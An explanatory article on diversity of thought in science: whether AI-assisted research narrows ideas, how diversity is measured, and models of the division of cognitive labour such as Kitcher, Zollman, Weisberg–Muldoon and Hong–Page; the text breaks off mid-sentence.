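# Diversity of Thought in Scientific Discovery and Whether AI-Assisted Research Narrows It

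## What does diversity of thought mean in research, and how is it measured?

Diversity of thought, or cognitive diversity, means differences among people in what they know, which questions they ask and how they approach a problem. In the study of science, the term describes communities of a few dozen to a few thousand researchers who work on the same topic, such as superconductors or the causes of inflation. Philosophers and social scientists have long argued that such a community discovers more when its members try different approaches. Since 2023, many researchers have asked whether scientists' work is becoming less varied because people in many fields now use a few similar AI systems to help them read, plan, code and write.

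Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of ideas, topics or methods across a group. It is easy to overlook because each member's work can be as good as before. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) make this point in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* about proposals from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each proposal may look new, feasible and coherent while the whole set repeats a few patterns. Reading the proposals one at a time will not reveal this, so researchers have to look at the whole set, decide which kind of variety matters, and find a way to measure it.

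### Topics, hypotheses, methods and people

Research on honeybees, for example, covers topics such as pollination, navigation and the sudden death of colonies. Researchers may hold several hypotheses about why colonies die, including mites, viruses, pesticides and poor forage. Their methods include field surveys and gene sequencing. The researchers range from entomologists to chemists, who have different training and access to different evidence.

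These kinds of diversity don't have to rise and fall together. Suppose a government funds an urgent research programme on dying bee colonies. Chemists and virologists join the field with their own hypotheses and instruments, so people, hypotheses and methods all become more varied while topics narrow towards one. Or suppose gene sequencing becomes cheap and half the field buys the same machine. Methods become less varied, but topics become more varied because researchers can now study viruses in wild bees that nobody could examine before.

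AI-generated research ideas can include new methods without addressing new questions. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems sets of five related papers and asked for new ideas. Only 10.5% of the ideas had a research question that was absent from the five papers, while 90.4% had a method that was absent from them. The small share of new questions is more notable because a question only had to be absent from five papers to count as new.

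In a many-analyst study, the organisers give several analysts the same question, usually with the same data, and compare their approaches. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) does this with AI agents. Because the question is fixed, this design can reveal a narrowing of methods but not of topics. A study of AI adoption in science, covering 41 million papers, provides evidence about topics but not about how many ways scientists approach each one.

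*The Epistemic Significance of Diversity* (Rolin, 2019) distinguishes cognitive diversity among researchers from social diversity, which covers moral and political values and social positions such as gender or nationality. Social diversity sometimes produces cognitive diversity. In the 1970s, for example, rival accounts of human evolution centred on "man-the-hunter" and "woman-the-gatherer", and each rested on assumptions about whose behaviour had mattered. But a laboratory with members from ten countries who all trained in the same technique may use a narrower range of methods than one with members from a single town.

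### Exploration, exploitation and the pull towards agreement

The usual terms for the choice each researcher faces between new and established directions come from the organisation theorist James March. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses "exploration" for search, experiment and risk in unproven directions, and "exploitation" for refining and applying what is already known to work. A chemist might exploit by spending a year improving a working catalyst, or explore by spending it on an untested class of materials. Exploration and exploitation compete for the same time and money. A group that only explores ends up with many half-developed ideas and little skill at any of them, while a group that only exploits can settle permanently on a second-rate solution.

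March also explains why people tend to favour exploitation over exploration. The benefits of exploitation are quick, fairly certain and close at hand, while those of exploration come late and often not at all. People who learn from experience therefore drift towards what already works, and as they get better at it, the alternatives look worse.

Some loss of variety, though, is part of successful learning, as when doctors came to agree that bacteria cause cholera. March built a simple simulation of how a group learns. Its world consists of 30 statements, each true or false. Fifty members start with random beliefs about them, and the organisation has an official code of beliefs that starts blank. At each step, members adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code is updated with beliefs from members whose beliefs are currently more accurate than the code's. In repeated runs, members became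 more alike as they became more knowledgeable, until everyone shared the same beliefs.

The shared beliefs at the end were not always true, however. They were more accurate when members adopted the code slowly, because the code could improve only by learning from people who still disagreed with it. Rolin credits the philosopher Kevin Zollman with the related idea of transient diversity, which is variety that lasts long enough for a community to test rival ideas before it settles on one. A measured fall in variety may therefore mean that a field has found the answer or that it stopped looking too soon, and we can't tell which from the size of the fall.

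### Four AI terms

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text. Developers feed an enormous quantity of writing through a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and gradually change those numbers so that the word that actually comes next receives a higher probability. To produce text, the software picks a next word according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The choice is partly random, so the same question can get different answers, and a setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models, and models from different companies often give similar answers.

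Post-training is the later stage of training a model. After the first stage, a model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, human ratings of its replies, or tasks that a computer can mark, so that preferred replies become more probable. This affects the variety of its replies because probabilities add up to one, and raising those of the preferred replies leaves less for the rest.

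A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through post-training on problems with checkable answers, to work through a problem at length before it replies. It writes out its working, sometimes over many pages, and may try an approach, find an error and start again. Some models have a setting that turns this behaviour on and off. Chen and colleagues used such a "thinking mode" to compare the research ideas that the same model generates with and without this reasoning.

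A research agent is a language model that carries out steps of research itself. Software lets the model search databases of papers or run code, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Tang and Yang tested several designs. In AI Scientist, the model searches the literature and criticises its own idea over five rounds. In Agent Laboratory, a language model plays both a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student in conversation, and in Co-Scientist, hypotheses compete in a tournament. In each run of their experiment, one model filled every role, so using several agents does not guarantee several points of view.

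### What a score of diversity might mean

Researchers have to choose a concept of diversity before they choose a formula to measure it, and the concepts can conflict. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* (Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a Sikh festival in Vancouver. The crowd has almost no diversity if diversity means an even spread over religions, but it may have plenty if diversity means resembling a reference population, provided that the main Sikh sects appear in the same proportions as among North American Sikhs. In research, an even spread over topics is seldom ideal, since some topics deserve more effort than others. Studies of AI often instead compare the spread of AI output with that of human papers, but the spread of the human papers may not have been a good one.

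*A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (Stirling, 2007) divides diversity into three parts: variety, the number of categories; balance, how evenly things are spread among them; and disparity, how different the categories are from one another. Twenty species of beetle are less diverse than a somewhat smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. An energy supply that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources may be less diverse than an equal mix of three similar ones.

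### Exploration breadth

Some measures of diversity use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A neural network called an embedding model produces it and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A list of two numbers gives the direction of an arrow on a sheet of paper. Real embeddings are much longer (the model that Tang and Yang used produces 2,560 numbers), but the geometry is the same, so texts on closely related subjects have arrows that point in nearly the same direction. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar the texts are. It is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives the cosine distance.

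A paper's abstract and an AI system's proposal differ in format, so Tang and Yang first had a language model extract the research question and the method from each. They joined the two, computed the embedding and scaled every arrow to length one. Exploration breadth is the average cosine distance over all pairs in the set. For *n* texts with embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₙ,

$$\text{Breadth} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1 - e_i \cdot e_j\right)$$

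where the dot stands for multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, which for arrows of length one gives the cosine. Three ideas with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and so a breadth of 0.4. Human papers within the same research area averaged 0.599 in Tang and Yang's data. That figure means little alone, because a different embedding model would give a different scale; comparisons make sense only between sets that went through the same procedure.

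### Normalised entropy

The other common approach sorts ideas into a fixed set of categories and asks how evenly they spread. Chen and colleagues, for instance, had a language model label each idea by the kind of gap it addresses (a contradiction, a missing explanation, disconnected bodies of work and so on, seven kinds in all) and by one of seven kinds of method. Normalised entropy turns the shares into a score from 0 to 1:

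$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 k}\sum_{c=1}^{k} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Here *k* is the number of categories and *p* is the share of ideas in each; an empty category adds nothing. Suppose a field has four topics with 25% of its papers on each. Each topic contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, so the sum is 2, and dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives a score of 1. If one topic has 70% of the papers and the others have 10% each, the large topic contributes about 0.36 and each small one about 0.33, so the sum is about 1.36 and the score about 0.68. If all the papers were on one topic, the score would be 0. The human ideas in Chen and colleagues' collection scored 0.926 for the kind of gap and 0.920 for the kind of method, close to an even spread.

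The entropy score is the same whichever topic is largest. If the 70% share moved from the first topic to the fourth, the field would have changed greatly, but the entropy would still be 0.68. Chen and colleagues therefore also report how much of one distribution would have to move to match the other. Entropy also doesn't measure disparity, so four topics within beetle taxonomy score the same as four topics across biology with the same shares. The result depends partly on how researchers draw the categories.

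### Shared wording and lost ideas

Embeddings avoid fixed categories, but *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) treats them as mixing meaning with style, and so reports a range of measures. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this mixing can matter. It re-examines an earlier claim that language models converge on the same answers. The earlier study counted two replies as convergent when their similarity passed 0.8, and its baseline was replies to unrelated prompts, which score around 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Half of those pairs scored above roughly 0.7, and between 20% and 32% passed 0.8. Much of the apparent agreement therefore came from answering the same question in a similar style, but not all of it,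 since the earlier study's same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often.

Tang and Yang's extraction step should remove some differences of format and style. But it also rewrites every text, human or machine, in one language model's phrasing, so it cannot remove the problem entirely.

Averages can also hide the loss of rare ideas. In a field of 100 papers, for example, 90 might follow one approach while the other ten each try a different one. If papers with the same approach are 0.2 apart and all others are 0.8 apart, the breadth, or average distance between papers, is about 0.31. Some years later, only two approaches remain, with 50 papers each. The breadth has risen to 0.50, and entropy over the original eleven categories has risen from about 0.23 to 0.29. Both scores rise because the papers are split more evenly, which outweighs the loss of the rare approaches.

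Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested this weakness. They assembled sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed only in the number, evenness or separation of their topics, and checked whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. They found that mean pairwise distance, the formula for exploration breadth, did worse than several alternatives, and they advise against using it. The result depends partly on the embedding model. With a model from the Qwen3 family, which Tang and Yang also used, the measure tracked the number and evenness of topics reasonably well. The test also used single sentences, so its results may not hold for whole papers.

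Tang and Yang repeated their analysis with a second measure, the average distance of each text from the centre of its set. This is less reassuring than it seems, because when texts are represented as arrows of length one, the average distance from the centre very nearly determines the average distance between pairs. Checking for rare ideas requires a different kind of measure, such as counting the distinct approaches that remain or looking at the small categories by name. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at the small categories when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies, followed by many rarer images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher.

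## Why would a research community with varied approaches discover more?

A field that drops its rare approaches loses something only if one of them might have succeeded. The philosopher Philip Kitcher expressed this idea mathematically in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), using an example from the history of chemistry. In 1774 nearly every chemist in Europe accepted that burning releases a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry, in which burning takes up oxygen, had replaced that theory. Kitcher imagines that the evidence stood at 0.51 to 0.49 in favour of phlogiston until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the two figures. If chemists always worked on the better-supported theory, all of them would have worked on phlogiston that morning and left it once they heard the news. Each chemist would have acted reasonably, but with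 the two theories so close, the community would have done better to keep some chemists on each.

The same can be true when the evidence strongly favors one side. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists' calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent, which counted heavily against Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory anyway, and it turned out to be right. Kitcher allows that du Toit's choice may have been irrational for an individual, but thinks geology was better off for it.

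### Ten scientists and two hypotheses

Suppose hypothesis A has a 0.6 chance of being true and its rival B has 0.3, which leaves a 0.1 chance that both are wrong. Ten scientists can work on the problem. Each one who works on the true hypothesis has a 50% chance of finding the answer, independently of the others, and work on a false hypothesis finds nothing. If all ten choose A, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

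$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.5^{10}) \approx 0.60$$

The term in brackets is 0.999, so ten people are almost certain to find the answer if A is true, and the last few of them add almost nothing. With six on A and four on B, the chance is

$$0.6 \times (1 - 0.5^{6}) + 0.3 \times (1 - 0.5^{4}) \approx 0.59 + 0.28 = 0.87$$

Moving four people costs about one percentage point on A and gains 28 on B.

Kitcher derived the best number of people to put on A when the first few workers add the most, as they do here:

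$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_A - \ln p_B}{2k}$$

*N* is the number of scientists, *p* is each hypothesis's chance of being true, and *k* measures how quickly extra workers raise the chance of success (here it is ln 2, about 0.69). The formula gives 5.5, and splits of 5 to 5 and 6 to 4 are equally good. It also implies that splitting matters more when there are more scientists. With two scientists, putting both on A or one on each hypothesis gives the same 45% chance of success, and splitting is better only with three or more.

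The example assumes that the scientists' chances of success are independent. If all ten used an instrument with the same fault, those working on the true hypothesis might succeed or fail together. In that case, putting all ten on A would find the answer only 30% of the time, while splitting them between the hypotheses would find it 45% of the time.

Sometimes everyone in a field should work on the same theory. Kitcher considers two rival theories and supposes that the field makes a large gain if everyone backs the true one and an equal loss if everyone backs the false one. If researchers split between them, the field makes a smaller gain later, provided the true theory overcomes its problems. When the theories have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 of being true, having everyone back the likelier one is worth on average only 2% of the large gain. If the smaller gain is half the large one, splitting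 is better as long as a true theory has more than a 4% chance of overcoming its problems. With the same gains but probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, everyone should back the likelier theory.

### Would scientists divide themselves this way?

A scientist who only wants to back the true hypothesis will choose A whatever the others do, and ten such scientists will all end up on A. Kitcher's surprising suggestion is that vainer people may do better. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful hypothesis has an equal chance of being the discoverer. The chances in the example are then:

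| Scientists on A and B | Chance that the community succeeds | Prize chance for each person on A | Prize chance for each person on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 59.9% | 6.0% | none there |
| 9 and 1 | 74.9% | 6.7% | 15.0% |
| 8 and 2 | 82.3% | 7.5% | 11.3% |
| 7 and 3 | 85.8% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 6 and 4 | 87.2% | 9.8% | 7.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 87.2% | 11.6% | 5.8% |

When all ten scientists work on approach A, one who moves to approach B raises their chance of the prize from 6% to 15%. A second and a third scientist also gain by moving, but a fourth would lower their chance from 8.5% to 7.0%. The community therefore settles with seven scientists on A and three on B, and finds the answer about 86% of the time.

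This breaks down if an approach needs a critical mass. Suppose 100 scientists face the same chances of 0.6 and 0.3, but each hypothesis needs 30 people to realise its full chance, and the first few achieve very little. Under Kitcher's formula for this case, a scientist who moves to B alone has about a 0.1% chance of the prize, against 0.6% for staying. Nobody moves, and the community has a 60% chance of success when it could have 90%. If a laboratory director takes eight people along to B, each of the eight has a chance of nearly 0.7%. Others then gain by following one at a time, until about 67 people are on A and 33 on B. Kitcher concludes that some autocracy in laboratories can make a field more flexible.

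Prize-seekers also need to know how promising each approach is and how many rivals are working on it. Kitcher defends this assumption as an idealised version of scientists' rough sense that a method is overcrowded. But on the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg says he and Ryan Muldoon have argued that slightly weakening two key assumptions is enough to undo Kitcher's result and a related one by Michael Strevens.

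Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the prestige and the runner-up gets little or nothing. Strevens (2003) argues that this rule leads to an efficient division of labour, because a newcomer to a crowded approach is unlikely to be first, which makes less crowded approaches more attractive. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this argument assumes findings can be replicated. Kitcher's model similarly assumes that everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct. If a published result may be false, somebody has to repeat the work, and the priority rule gives almost no credit for that. A field could therefore spread its researchers well across the rival hypotheses and still be bad at finding out which of them is true.

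### What happens as results come in

The scientists in Kitcher's model know the chances from the start, but Kevin Zollman asked what happens when scientists learn them from one another's results. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) simulates a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal devised. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains this model with doctors who choose between two drugs.

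The old drug works for 50% of patients, and everyone knows this. The new drug works for either 50.1% or 49.9%, and nobody knows which, though in fact it is the better one. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that the new drug is better. In each round, doctors whose belief is above 0.5 give the new drug to 1,000 patients, and the others give the old one. Every doctor then looks at their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, and revises the belief by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For *s* successes and *f* failures with the new drug, the odds that it is better change like this:

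$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \left(\frac{0.501}{0.499}\right)^{s-f}$$

Suppose a doctor's belief is 0.6, or odds of 1.5. The new drug works for 480 patients and fails for 520, which is unlucky but not extraordinary. The odds fall by about 15%, the belief drops to 0.56, and the doctor keeps prescribing the new drug. If two colleagues report the same results in that round, the belief drops to 0.48 instead, and the doctor goes back to the old drug.

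Doctors learn nothing about the new drug from results with the old one, because everyone already knows the old drug's success rate. So if every doctor's belief that the new drug is better falls below 0.5, no more evidence about it appears and the community stays with the worse treatment permanently.

Zollman compared three kinds of network, each with three to ten members. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a cycle, each person sees only the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one member in the middle who is connected to all the others. Zollman also simulated every possible network of six members. Denser networks reached agreement sooner, but more often agreed on the worse option. In a complete network, an unlucky run of results reaches everyone at once and can lead them all to abandon the new drug. In a cycle, only a few people see the bad run, so someone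 further round keeps testing the drug, and the good results eventually reach those who gave up on it. A field whose members all consult the same AI model might behave like the complete network.

In a second version, published in 2010, neither success rate is known in advance, and some scientists can start with firmer beliefs than others. Firm beliefs had the same effect as sparse communication, because stubborn scientists don't abandon an option after one bad run. But when Zollman combined very firm beliefs with sparse communication, many communities still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Zollman therefore aimed for transient diversity rather than diversity as such. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) also stress that whatever keeps alternatives alive can delay agreement on a theory that works.

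### The peptic ulcer case

Zollman's historical example is peptic ulcer, an open sore in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. From the late nineteenth century, the two main explanations were excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a study of stomach tissue from more than 1,000 people that found no bacteria and concluded that earlier sightings came from contamination. For the next two decades, few people looked for bacteria. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, could not get his results published and was eventually fined.

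In 1979 Robin Warren saw the bacteria in a human stomach. His collaborator Barry Marshall could not persuade colleagues, so he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. The two shared a Nobel Prize in 2005 for showing that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* is the main cause of ulcers. Palmer had used a stain that shows stomach tissue well but these bacteria poorly. In Zollman's account, the doctors who believed Palmer behaved sensibly, and the damage came from one misleading study that reached and convinced nearly everyone.

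Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked whether the bacterial hypothesis still had followers for Palmer to discourage. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers, published between 1943 and 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it in any detail, while 145 used words containing "acid". Doctors had become interested in stress and in an "ulcer personality", and surgeons were getting good results by cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion. The search leaves out work in other languages, and it can't show when the hypothesis lost its support. But researchers had mostly abandoned the hypothesis already, so it is hard to see how Palmer could have caused this.

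Doctors may instead have shared too little information. In 1940 A. Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron reported spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned that one kind of stain was unsuitable for finding them. Palmer later used that kind of stain, even though he cited their paper. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s and that information flowed poorly among the researchers, which is the opposite of Zollman's diagnosis.

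The ulcer story therefore fits Kitcher's argument better than Zollman's. Too few scientists pursued a promising line of work, and patients went without a cure for decades, but nothing in the record suggests that this happened because doctors were too well connected. Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find another example to support Zollman's argument. Continental drift and Mendel's genetics are also famous cases of neglect, but a widely shared, misleading result doesn't seem to have led scientists astray in either case.

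### When does less communication help?

The effect in the simulations is also narrower than Zollman first thought. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the 2007 model over a wider range of settings, with at least 10,000 runs for each. A researcher would need about a million trials to reliably tell a 50% success rate from a 50.1% one. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each, the cycle's advantage over the complete network falls below two percentage points when the new drug works 51% of the time, and disappears at 52.5%. The advantage grows when each doctor treats fewer patients per round, since small samples mislead more often, and it shrinks as the community gets larger.

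Sparse communication can make a community much slower to reach an answer. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1%, the complete network settled on the better drug in 99.12% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds, while the cycle did so in every run but took 1,977.

So less communication helps only when the problem is hard, the community is small and each batch of evidence is small. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that it would be odd to advise scientists who are already short of data to share less of it. A community could instead require more evidence before it drops an option, or keep a few people testing the less popular one. A later model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman supports this. Its scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse, and when they do so often enough, the complete network outperforms the cycle.

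Nobody knows which real fields resemble the hard cases. Rosenstock and colleagues cite one experiment in which people searched for high payoffs, and less connected groups seemed to do better on harder searches. They conclude that the case for restricting communication is weaker than it looked, but that communities need some transient diversity in all the models they discuss.

### Science as a landscape

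In both Kitcher's and Zollman's models, scientists choose between two options and the problem then ends. Much research is more open-ended. For example, one group of chemists made new building blocks for DNA, a second built them into a strand, and a third studied the strand's electronic properties, and none of these results closed the topic. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) models this kind of work by representing a topic as a grid. Each square stands for an approach, meaning a particular combination of question, instruments, analysis and background theory, and its height stands for how significant the results would be. The scientists start on flat ground without a map, and learn the height of a square by going there.

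Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of moving. "Controls" ignore everyone else. A control steps forward and keeps going if the new square is higher. If the square is lower, it steps back and picks a new direction at random. If the square is level, it stays put, except for a 2% chance of moving off in a random direction. "Followers" are drawn towards approaches that others have tried, while "mavericks" avoid them. Populations of only followers did worse than populations of only controls, and populations of only mavericks did far better than both. In mixed populations, followers achieved more because of the mavericks than they would have on their own. Weisberg and Muldoon recommend such a mixture for many fields.

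Their results on followers and mavericks have not held up well. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, identify errors behind the conclusion that scientists should divide their labour, and argue that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search. They also extend the model to more complicated landscapes, and are sceptical that learning from others helps there. This makes intuitive sense, because a colleague's success on a smooth hill indicates which way is up, but on a rugged landscape the square next to a good one may be worthless.

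*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* replicated the original simulation in a different programming language and got the same results, but small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow could alter those results substantially. This is a serious weakness, because nobody has measured how real scientists move between approaches closely enough to choose among such rules.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, argues instead that if mavericks do best on their own, Weisberg and Muldoon's model implies that everyone should be a maverick, which would leave no division of labour. Thoma attributes this result to implausible modelling choices and offers another landscape model in which, with one restriction, a community benefits from having both people who look for new areas and people who work through the areas already found.

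Hong and Page's theorem about varied teams of problem-solvers belongs to the same family of search models. Huang (2023), in *Landscapes and Bandits*, combines landscape searches with Zollman's kind of model and finds that demographic diversity helps most in a group whose members otherwise approach problems in the same way. A group that copies can also preserve variety if its members are less selective about whom they copy. In the simulations of *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a random solution from among those better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one available.

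## Do varied teams beat uniformly strong ones?

The simulated scientists who spread out over rival hypotheses or drugs are all equally able, so their community gains variety without losing skill. Applicants to a real laboratory differ in ability, so the most varied team a director could hire may look weaker on paper. *Diversity isn't just about justice*, Good Authority's interview with the social scientist Scott Page, uses chopping wood as an example of work where the best team is the fastest people, since someone who fells ten trees an hour and someone who fells eight will fell 18 between them. Page argues that people's contributions don't add up this way in aircraft design or neuroscience.

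### Ten searchers on a ring

Hong and Page (2004) make the best-known argument for varied teams in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulate a problem as a ring of 2,000 spots. Each spot stands for a possible solution, such as a petrol engine design, and has a random value between 0 and 100. Each searcher has a rule of three different step lengths between 1 and 12. A searcher with the rule (1, 4, 11) at spot 500 first looks at spot 501. If that is no better, it looks at 504. If 504 is better, it moves there and looks 11 spots further on, at 515. It keeps cycling through its three steps until none of them leads to a higher value.

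There are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 such rules. Hong and Page scored each searcher by the average value at which it stopped across all 2,000 starting spots. They then compared a team of the ten highest scorers with a team of ten searchers picked at random. Team members take turns, each starting where the previous one got stuck, and keep cycling until none of them can find anything better.

In one typical run, the ten best searchers averaged 87.1 on their own and the ten random ones 85.6. As teams, the best scored 93.2 and the random ones 94.7. Over 50 runs, the best searchers' team averaged 92.56 and the random team 94.53. When steps could be up to 20 spots long, the gap widened, with averages of 93.52 and 96.08.

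The random team wins because the best searchers are too alike. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, reran the simulation with teams of nine, and the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. On one ring they report, the nine best searchers all used the step lengths 4 and 12, and together they used only five of the twelve possible lengths. Nine random searchers use about eleven on average. A team gets stuck only at a spot at least as good as every spot its members can check, so a team that can check eleven other spots usually ends up higher than a team that can check five.

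The random team also gives up very little ability. In the typical run, the best of the 1,320 searchers scored 87.3 and the worst scored 84.3. No searcher in this simulation is a novice, so Hong and Page's slogan for their results, "diversity trumps ability", doesn't mean that novices beat masters.

### The theorem and the objection to it

Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on four main conditions:

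- Every searcher ends up somewhere at least as good as where it started.
- No searcher always finds the best solution.
- For every solution short of the best, someone in the pool can find an improvement.
- One searcher is better on average than all the others.

Suppose searchers are drawn from the pool at random, with repeats allowed. By the theorem, there are two numbers, *N*₁ and a larger *N*, for which a group of *N*₁ randomly drawn searchers does better than a group of the *N*₁ individually best searchers out of *N* drawn.

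The mathematician Abigail Thompson explains the proof with a die. Suppose the pool has six searchers, one for each face, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick a team that includes all six searchers, and by the third condition, that team always reaches the best solution. In 10,000 throws, number 1 will come up about 1,667 times, so the best 50 picks are all copies of number 1. The copies all get stuck in the same places, so this team does no better than number 1 alone, who sometimes fails.

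Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, concludes that the theorem is trivial because it compares a team that includes everybody with a team of identical members who search as one. To apply it, a manager would have to clone the applicants and hire more clones than there were original applicants. People also don't behave like these clones, since ten people painting a house will not all paint the same wall.

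Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. If two solutions have the same value, a searcher may leave the first only by moving to the second, which satisfies the formal condition without improving anything. Ruling out ties fixes this, and Grim and colleagues point out that Page had added a sufficient condition in a 2007 book. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn goes further, calling Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity.

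The theorem can be valid and still be of almost no use to a laboratory director. Hong and Page say that their result holds "in the limit", with a large pool and a large random team. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, accept the proof but see no responsible way to use it to choose among a finite number of real candidates. The theorem doesn't even apply to the simulation. On a ring of 2,000 spots, the highest spot is usually out of reach from the second-highest, so every searcher who lands on the second-highest is stuck, which breaks the theorem's third condition. The case for varied teams therefore rests on the simulation.

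### Randomness or diversity?

Thompson also objected to the simulation. Computer scientists have known for decades that adding randomness to a procedure can improve it, and Thompson argued that the random team won for this reason and that "diversity" was a label attached afterwards. To test this, Thompson built teams with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. If diversity were the cause, these teams should have beaten the random ones, but every one did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

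The result depends on how Hong and Page measured diversity. They compared two rules position by position, so (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) count as completely different even though both searchers look one, two and three spots ahead. A team can therefore get the maximum diversity score even if many of its members look in the same places. The supplement to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* instead simulates teams whose members repeat one another's step lengths as little as possible. Only the first member is chosen at random, and these teams beat random ones on every kind of ring in the comparison.

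Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, also defends diversity as the explanation, and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they define and measure it. This seems right. A random draw is an easy way to get a team whose members look in different places, but choosing members deliberately can work better if one knows which differences matter. Thompson's experiment shows that a high diversity score doesn't help if it measures the wrong differences.

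### When experience carries over

A more damaging problem is that nobody in the simulation can be an expert. A real expert on fuel efficiency who can judge this year's cars should also be able to judge next year's. But the values on the ring are random, so a rule that does well on one ring has no advantage on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest that the "best" searchers are the luckiest.

To allow for expertise, Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother. They gave random values to only about every third, fifth or tenth spot and drew straight lines between them, so that neighbouring spots had similar values. A searcher's score on one of these rings predicted its score on others, and the same steps kept appearing among the best searchers. A step of 1 is good for climbing a slope, and a step of 12 is good for jumping across a valley.

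Once the random values were more than about four spots apart on average, the team of best searchers outscored the random team, but only slightly. With a spacing of six, for example, the best searchers scored 0.760 and the random ones 0.756 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reijula and Kuorikoski also changed the ring by adding a staircase of rising values that a searcher with the right steps could climb. Able teams generally did better here too, though the difference disappeared in teams of more than ten.

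Reijula and Kuorikoski also found that in nearly half of the original simulation's runs, the ten random searchers together had all twelve step lengths. Such a team checks every spot within reach and needs no skill. A laboratory can't do the equivalent, because no ten chemists know every method in chemistry.

Varied teams regain some of their advantage when the simulation changes again. With more possible step lengths, the best searchers cover a smaller share of them. As a rough rule, random teams win once the longest step is at least three times the average spacing. Random teams also do better in what Grim and colleagues call a tournament. Instead of taking turns as in the relay, all members search from the same spot at once, and everyone moves to the best spot anyone has found.

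Mixed teams do best on many rings. In tournaments, teams with at least one top searcher and at least one random one always beat teams of only one kind, and the best mixture had three or four top searchers out of nine. In the relay, on smoother rings, the best mixture had seven or eight. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) proves an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", in a version of the same framework that allows team members to disagree. The model can therefore favour either varied or uniformly strong teams, depending on whether skill carries over from one problem to the next and on how many approaches there are to try.

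### Why a crowd can be more accurate than its members

Some research involves estimating a quantity, such as the age of a rock or the effect of a drug, rather than searching for a solution. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* notes that in earlier studies diversity mattered more than individual ability for estimation, while ability mattered more for hard technical problems.

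The mathematics of estimates is simpler and nobody disputes it. Suppose the true value is *t*, each person makes a guess *g*, and the average of the guesses is *m*. Each person's error has two parts:

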